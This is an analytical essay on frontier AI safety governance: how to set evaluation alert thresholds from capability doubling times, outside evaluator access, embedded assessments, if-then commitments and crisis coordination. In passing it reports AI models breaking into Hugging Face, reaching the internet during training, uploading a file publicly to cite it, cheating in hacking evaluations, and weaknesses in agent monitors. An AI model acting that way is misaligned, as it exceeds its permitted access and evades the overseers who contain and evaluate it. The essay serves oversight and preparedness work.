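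The wording on outside evaluation is looser still. Under their current policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

### Where to set the alert threshold

A warning is useful only if the developer can finish responding before models become dangerous. The alert threshold should therefore depend on how fast the skill being evaluated is growing and how long the response takes.

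Suppose a skill doubles every D months. If a model is at level A now, the best models will be at A × 2^(t/D) after t months. Let T be the total delay between crossing the alert threshold and having safeguards in place, and let L be the dangerous level. The safeguards arrive in time if A × 2^(T/D) is no higher than L, so the highest acceptable alert threshold is

A = L / 2^(T/D).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours. The developer needs four weeks for testing, two for a decision and ten to build safeguards, a total of 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months. If the length of the tasks the model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3.7/4), or about 1.9, in that time. The alert threshold should therefore be 16 / 1.9, or about 8.4 hours.

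This assumes that the developer notices the crossing immediately. If it tests every three months, a model might cross the threshold the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. The delay would then be 6.7 months and the factor 3.2, so the alert threshold would fall to 5 hours. The average wait for the next test would be half as long, but for a severe harm it is safer to plan for the longest wait.

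| Doubling time | Growth over 16 weeks | Alert threshold | Growth with three months between tests | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 11.6 hours | 1.8 times | 9.0 hours |
| 4 months | 1.9 times | 8.4 hours | 3.2 times | 5.0 hours |
| 89 days | 2.4 times | 6.7 hours | 4.9 times | 3.3 hours |

The formula depends only on the total delay, so cutting a week from the time needed to add safeguards has the same effect as cutting a week from the interval between tests. With a four-month doubling time, moving from quarterly to monthly tests would raise the threshold from 5 hours to 7.1 hours. A developer that kept testing quarterly but added safeguards two months faster would get the same increase.

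Developers may be able to respond much faster. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said a central service had cut the time needed to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. If the imagined developer cut its response time by the same six weeks, the delay without a wait between tests would be ten weeks, and the threshold would be 10.7 hours.

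The formula assumes smooth progress, but capability jumps when a new model appears. If a developer produces a major model every six months and the skill doubles every four months, each model is about 2.8 times as capable as the last. One model could be at 6 hours, below the 8.4-hour threshold, and the next at 17 hours. To get a warning from the earlier model, the developer would need a threshold of about 5.7 hours. Testing checkpoints would help because they fall between the two models.

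If a well-equipped attacker could get the model to complete tasks 1.5 times as long as the testers did, the developer should also lower the 8.4 hours to 5.6 to allow for weak elicitation.

The formula also needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as hours of expert work. Percentages don't work because a model that scores 60% on a biology quiz cannot score 120%. For skills that evaluators measure only with quizzes, the formula supports little more than the general advice to set the threshold lower when the response is slow.

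### Why doubling times are uncertain

Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing have changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, UK AISI thought that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By May 2026, AISI said the doubling took only a few months and was getting faster, and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. METR's January 2026 figures, which cover mostly software tasks, give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but 196 days since 2019. METR later cut its values for some recent models by up to 20%. In June, Anthropic estimated a doubling time of roughly four months.

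Part of the difference comes from real acceleration and part from the method. UK AISI's work on computing limits shows that the apparent speed of progress changes when evaluators let agents use more computing power. UK AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so its estimates depend partly on how it scores attempts that involve cheating. Its trend comes from a narrow set of hacking tasks, so skill at laboratory work or persuasion may not double at the same rate.

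Overestimating the doubling time is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the developer assumes eight months and sets the threshold at 11.6 hours, but the true doubling time is four months. Models will reach the dangerous level eight weeks after the alert, and the safeguards will arrive eight weeks after that. If the developer assumes four months and the truth is eight, the safeguards will be ready about 16 weeks early. This wastes some money and may restrict users needlessly, but it doesn't leave anyone exposed to hacking. For severe harms, developers should therefore choose a doubling time near the short end of the plausible range.

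Governments face a related deadline when a developer restricts access to a dangerous model. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If this pattern continues, governments should start protecting hospitals and power companies when the first closed model with a dangerous skill appears, because a similar model may soon be free to download. A 16-week response would finish just before the four-month mark.

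### How long outside evaluators need

Testing by outsiders usually adds to the delay. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A few days are enough to run automated tests that evaluators have already prepared, as in the lightest tier of UK AISI's scheme, but leave little time to find out why a test failed. With more than 20 business days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, adapt and debug them, and run them again. They are then less likely to miss a danger or overstate one.

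In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they spent only six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

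More days would not have given evaluators the access they lacked, so the length of an evaluation is not enough to judge its depth. In *Expanding External Access*, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only send the model messages and read its answers, which might be enough for a minor update. The second adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about the model, and suits a significant jump in capability. The third adds full access to those workings and lets evaluators train the model further, and suits the largest jumps. Deeper access can sometimes save time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible answer get more precise results from the same number of questions.

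With a longer evaluation window, employees have to spend more time supervising the evaluators, answering their questions, and protecting the model and the company's secrets while outsiders have access. The release may also have to wait, which delays revenue and the benefits to customers.

The extra time has a fairly small effect on the alert threshold, though. In the example, three more weeks of testing would lower the threshold from 8.4 hours to 7.5. The longer test is worth that reduction if it finds dangers that the shorter one would miss.

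The model may also change during a long test. If evaluators receive a checkpoint on 1 March and report on 29 March while the developer continues training, their report describes a model that the developer won't release. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 17% in four weeks, and a single change in training could matter more than that. Freezing the model would solve the problem but delay the release. A better compromise for most models is to evaluate a late checkpoint thoroughly, then run the quick tests on the final version and reopen the evaluation if the results differ. Evaluators should also keep access to the version they tested so that others can repeat their work.

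### Fixed visits or continuous access

METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were early examples of embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

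An embedded assessment can run for a fixed period, for as long as the evaluators need, or continuously. The developer can choose the date, or evaluators can come at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. A fixed-length visit is easier to plan and takes up less of the staff's time, but the evaluators may leave before they can see whether the developer's fixes work. If the developer also chooses the date, it can pick a quiet month.

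In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. They accept periodic visits of flexible length as an interim solution. By contrast, an Illinois law they cite requires large developers to hire an outside auditor once a year. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about eightfold between annual audits.

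Continuous assessment seems right for internal agents, whose permissions and tasks can change every week. Apart from the work it creates, its main drawback is that evaluators who spend a year beside the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators, although each new person would need time to learn the systems. A fixed period is probably enough to test a finished model's biological knowledge.

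### The dispute over British access

All of these schedules assume that evaluators have access to the model. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI has typically tested such models before release. This time, Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with British testers until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had already written in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to another model, Mythos 5.1, at its release.

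On 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as the end of an American block, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the government did not list every model the institute was testing, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The institute relies on voluntary agreements, and Narayan said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

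A government may have good reasons to check a model's military or hacking uses before foreign testers see it. But if a second team has to wait for the first, either the release is delayed or the second team tests the model after release. Outsiders can then test the public version, but only with its safeguards in place and within usage limits that may prevent them from running enough tests. If the hypothetical developer waited for a second four-week evaluation after the first, its total delay would grow from 16 weeks to 20, and it would have to lower its alert threshold from 8.4 hours to 7.2. If both teams tested at the same time, the threshold could stay at 8.4 hours.

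## What makes an early finding lead to action?

An early finding is most likely to lead to action if people agreed on a response before they knew the result, someone has the authority to order that response, the measures are ready to use, and the other organisations that must act know what to expect. Several AI developers have written response rules and appointed people to apply them. Companies and governments have done much less to prepare for acting together.

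If any of these four conditions fails, that can stop the response. In the earlier illustration, testing early avoided 5.6 units of expected damage if people acted on every correct alarm. Suppose each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. People then act on 0.8^4, or about 41%, of correct alarms, and the damage avoided falls to 2.3 units. If one condition always held, the damage avoided would rise to 2.9 units, about the same gain as raising the test's sensitivity from 70% to 90%. With numbers like these, a developer that already has a fair test might prevent more damage by deciding who can stop a release than by writing more test questions.

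### Agreeing on the response in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if a model reaches a certain level of capability. A company that makes one has to notice when the model reaches that level, but doesn't have to predict when it will. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare evaluations under such a commitment to tripwires in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Agreeing on the measure beforehand also makes it harder for an organisation to explain a warning away, because staff no longer have to argue about what it means for the launch.

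After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, many of which contain commitments of this kind. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), new laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies accountable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model at the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to trigger that requirement.

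The word "sufficiently" leaves the hardest judgement until after the result is known. OpenAI has a more specific rule for alerts about model behaviour during training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies even when staff are still unsure, which is common with early warnings.

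OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends this reasoning to whole training runs. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Training would then stop unless somebody could justify continuing. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

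The main weakness of an if-then commitment is that the company can change it. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a pledge to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for the model's capabilities, but the company removed the pledge in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic will now slow down only if rivals take measures that others can verify.

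Anthropic's argument is reasonable for misuse, since criminals could turn to a competitor's model. It is less convincing for dangers inside the company, such as a model that breaks out of a test, because a pause removes that danger whatever competitors do. OpenAI has a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this did not increase overall risk. If every company waits for the others, none has to act first. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that a company may still act alone, although OpenAI also decided when to resume.

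Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company has kept its promise. Mengesha and colleagues note that the capability levels in these policies differ substantially between developers, and that nobody outside the company can reliably confirm that a model has reached one.

### Who can order the response

Since its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the protections change from stage to stage. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

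Employees can later give a model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour, on monitoring and on limits in the surrounding software. The review before internal use is therefore well timed, because it comes just before the model gains permissions that employees might be reluctant to give up.

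Management still has most of the authority over these decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to the November post, the conclusions of a stage review "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so some may never reach it. So the people who can delay a release are largely those who must answer for the lost revenue, though they sometimes refuse to release a model, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

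The European Commission, which has no product to launch, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

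However, developers do not need the Commission's approval before each release, and the Commission depends heavily on them for information. OpenAI's staff can stop a training run within an hour, but the Commission would need time to gather evidence and hear the company's side. Its powers also mainly cover models in the EU market, so an order to withdraw a model there would not necessarily stop employees in California from using it.

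Only the company is likely to act fast enough when a problem appears suddenly during training. The Commission is more useful when a company has found a problem and decided to carry on anyway, if the Commission finds out.

### Having the measures ready

An order achieves little if nobody can carry it out in time. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way for governments to work out which measures they need to prepare. They listed 65 measures, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that customers are already using. Their scenarios, about 28 in all, cover loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied features such as whether someone intended the harm, to avoid choosing only the scenarios they thought most likely.

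For each measure in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions. Does the situation call for the measure? Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it? Would the response fail without it? They then score how much the measure would improve the outcome and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale. The lowest harm score means the measure would take only money and effort. The highest means the harm would last for years after the measure ended, or would fall on people who faced little of the original danger.

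The table applies part of this method to the imagined model that is good at finding software flaws. The ratings are invented.

| Measure | Usable without preparation? | Effect on the outcome | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately warn the largest software makers | Yes | Partial | Low |
| Order cloud companies to shut down stolen copies | No, it needs legal powers and a way to find the copies | Major | Medium, because some legitimate customers may lose service |
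| Withdraw the model from every customer | No, hospitals and others need a replacement | Major | Severe, if patients miss treatment |

These ratings depend on when a government acts, so raters divide a scenario into a series of moments. They judge a measure's effect and harm at the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it would still reach its target. To decide whether the government could improvise the measure, they look at the last moment before it would become less effective or more harmful. If the government could not have put the measure together by then, it needed to prepare. An early evaluation can help in this scheme because a government with a clear test result may know sooner that it should act.

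Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 measures, and judged that 12 of those 13 generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments could use their existing health agencies and cybersecurity teams against the last two. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 measures at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had prepared most of them might still fail.

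Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every government goal tested. The exception was a government that counted only measures that could decide the outcome of a crisis. Coordination helps a little in most crises, but mobilising institutions could be decisive in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use.

The percentages are rough because the research team supplied the ratings itself, with at most two for each measure in a scenario. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. The broader finding that most measures need preparation is easier to believe, because a government can't pass a law or train inspectors during an emergency. The method also doesn't address when to fund the preparation.

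Companies have to prepare too. When one of OpenAI's models reached the internet during training in September 2026, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were unsure whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes Control Room, a system that can now block a job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works even if the job ignores a command to shut down, but someone still has to decide to use it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 also include shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming that agents are contained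 before they resume work.

### Coordinating with others who must act

Some harms are beyond the control of the company that discovers them. If a model can break into hospital computers, the hospitals and their software suppliers have to fix the security flaws. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. A company may know what it will do when a model reaches a certain capability level, but not how cloud providers, governments or competitors will respond.

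Mengesha thinks companies will keep neglecting this work because they pay for it while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, since a precise plan limits their freedom and weakens their position in negotiations. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, people who did not know where the danger point was stopped contributing enough to avoid a disaster, even though they would have preferred to cooperate. AI developers disagree about where the danger point is, and they also worry about competitors.

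Other fields have partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for the severity of accidents. AI developers have no equivalent. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the industry had no explicit standards for disclosing misalignment incidents. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had all reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI had only just disclosed that in October 2025 one of its models uploaded a file to a public website so that it could cite the file as a source.

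Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, government agencies, and operators of power grids and similar services would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to warn hospitals. Because the plans could reveal weaknesses, only the authority and the organisations involved might see them in full.

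Organisations that filed good plans might receive government contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation. They could also put up a bond, a sum they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The bond seems the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company can file an impressive plan without intending to follow it. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and the risk that a full registry could make people overconfident.

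A registry can start without a global agreement. Mengesha suggests beginning in one country, or between two allies, with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha answers the objection that nobody could enforce the plans by arguing that coordinating imperfectly now is better than waiting to do it perfectly. That is persuasive for the exercises, which would reveal missing telephone numbers and legal powers even if no plan were binding. It is less persuasive for pauses, because a company has much to gain by breaking its promise. A registry could still help companies that say they will slow down only if their competitors do, because they could see whether anyone had made a matching promise.

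Even without a registry, governments could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that its staff already know the people they would need to call, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. They cite research by the policy institute Chatham House, which found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, such networks of contacts formed only after the crisis had begun. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Those reports will reduce harm only if the officials who receive them can act on them.

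### When the agreed response is wrong

People who decide on a response in advance may know less than those who later carry it out. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the resulting preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. AI policies can go out of date faster. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or crossing capability levels that the company had largely set in 2023.

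A company can keep much of the benefit of deciding early by making the agreed response the default. The response goes ahead unless a named person decides otherwise, writes down the reason and sets an end date for the exception. Suppose a model reaches the alert threshold only because it found the test answers online. An exception would be sensible while evaluators fixed the test, and the written record would let others check that they did.

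Exceptions could become routine. If a company granted them for nine alerts out of ten, either its threshold would be too low or its managers would be ignoring the rule. Someone outside the launch team could check the records to find out which. The company could also require board approval for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights.

The company should also review the default from time to time, preferably when no alert is waiting for a decision. Mengesha favours regular review of the registry for similar reasons. Mengesha and colleagues propose revisiting a government's scenarios whenever conditions chosen beforehand occur. They warn that American emergency scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape planning long after the threats had changed.

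### Following one alert

Suppose the company with the imagined hacking model tests a checkpoint and finds that it can complete tasks that take an expert 8.4 hours, which is exactly the company's alert threshold. The dangerous level is 16 hours, and the company expects to have safeguards ready in 16 weeks. The delays in the table are invented.

| What the response needs | What should happen | Where it stalls | Extra delay |
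|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed response | Staff start a comprehensive evaluation and begin work on safeguards | The policy calls only for appropriate measures, so staff argue about whether the result is a fluke | 3 weeks |
| Authority | The head of safety orders the work | The head of safety can only make a recommendation, and the executives have already announced a release date | 2 weeks |
| Ready measures | Engineers build a filter and retrain the model | The engineers are busy with the launch | 4 weeks |
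| Coordination | Software makers repair the flaws that the model can find | Nobody has arranged how to share the findings securely | Unknown |

The extra nine weeks bring the total to 25 weeks. If the skill doubles every four months, the best models will by then complete tasks about 23 hours long, and they will have passed the dangerous level nine weeks earlier. The safeguards will therefore be late, even though the test result was correct and came in time.

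The company could have avoided those nine weeks on its own by writing down what a result of 8.4 hours would trigger, letting the head of safety start the work without asking permission, and reserving a few engineers for it.

The repairs are harder to speed up because other companies have to make them. A software maker that receives an unexpected message about dozens of serious flaws has to confirm that the message is genuine, reproduce the flaws and persuade its customers to install the corrections. The AI company could shorten this work by agreeing on contacts and a secure way to share findings before it runs the test. If it waits until the alert, making these arrangements will use up part of the 16 weeks.
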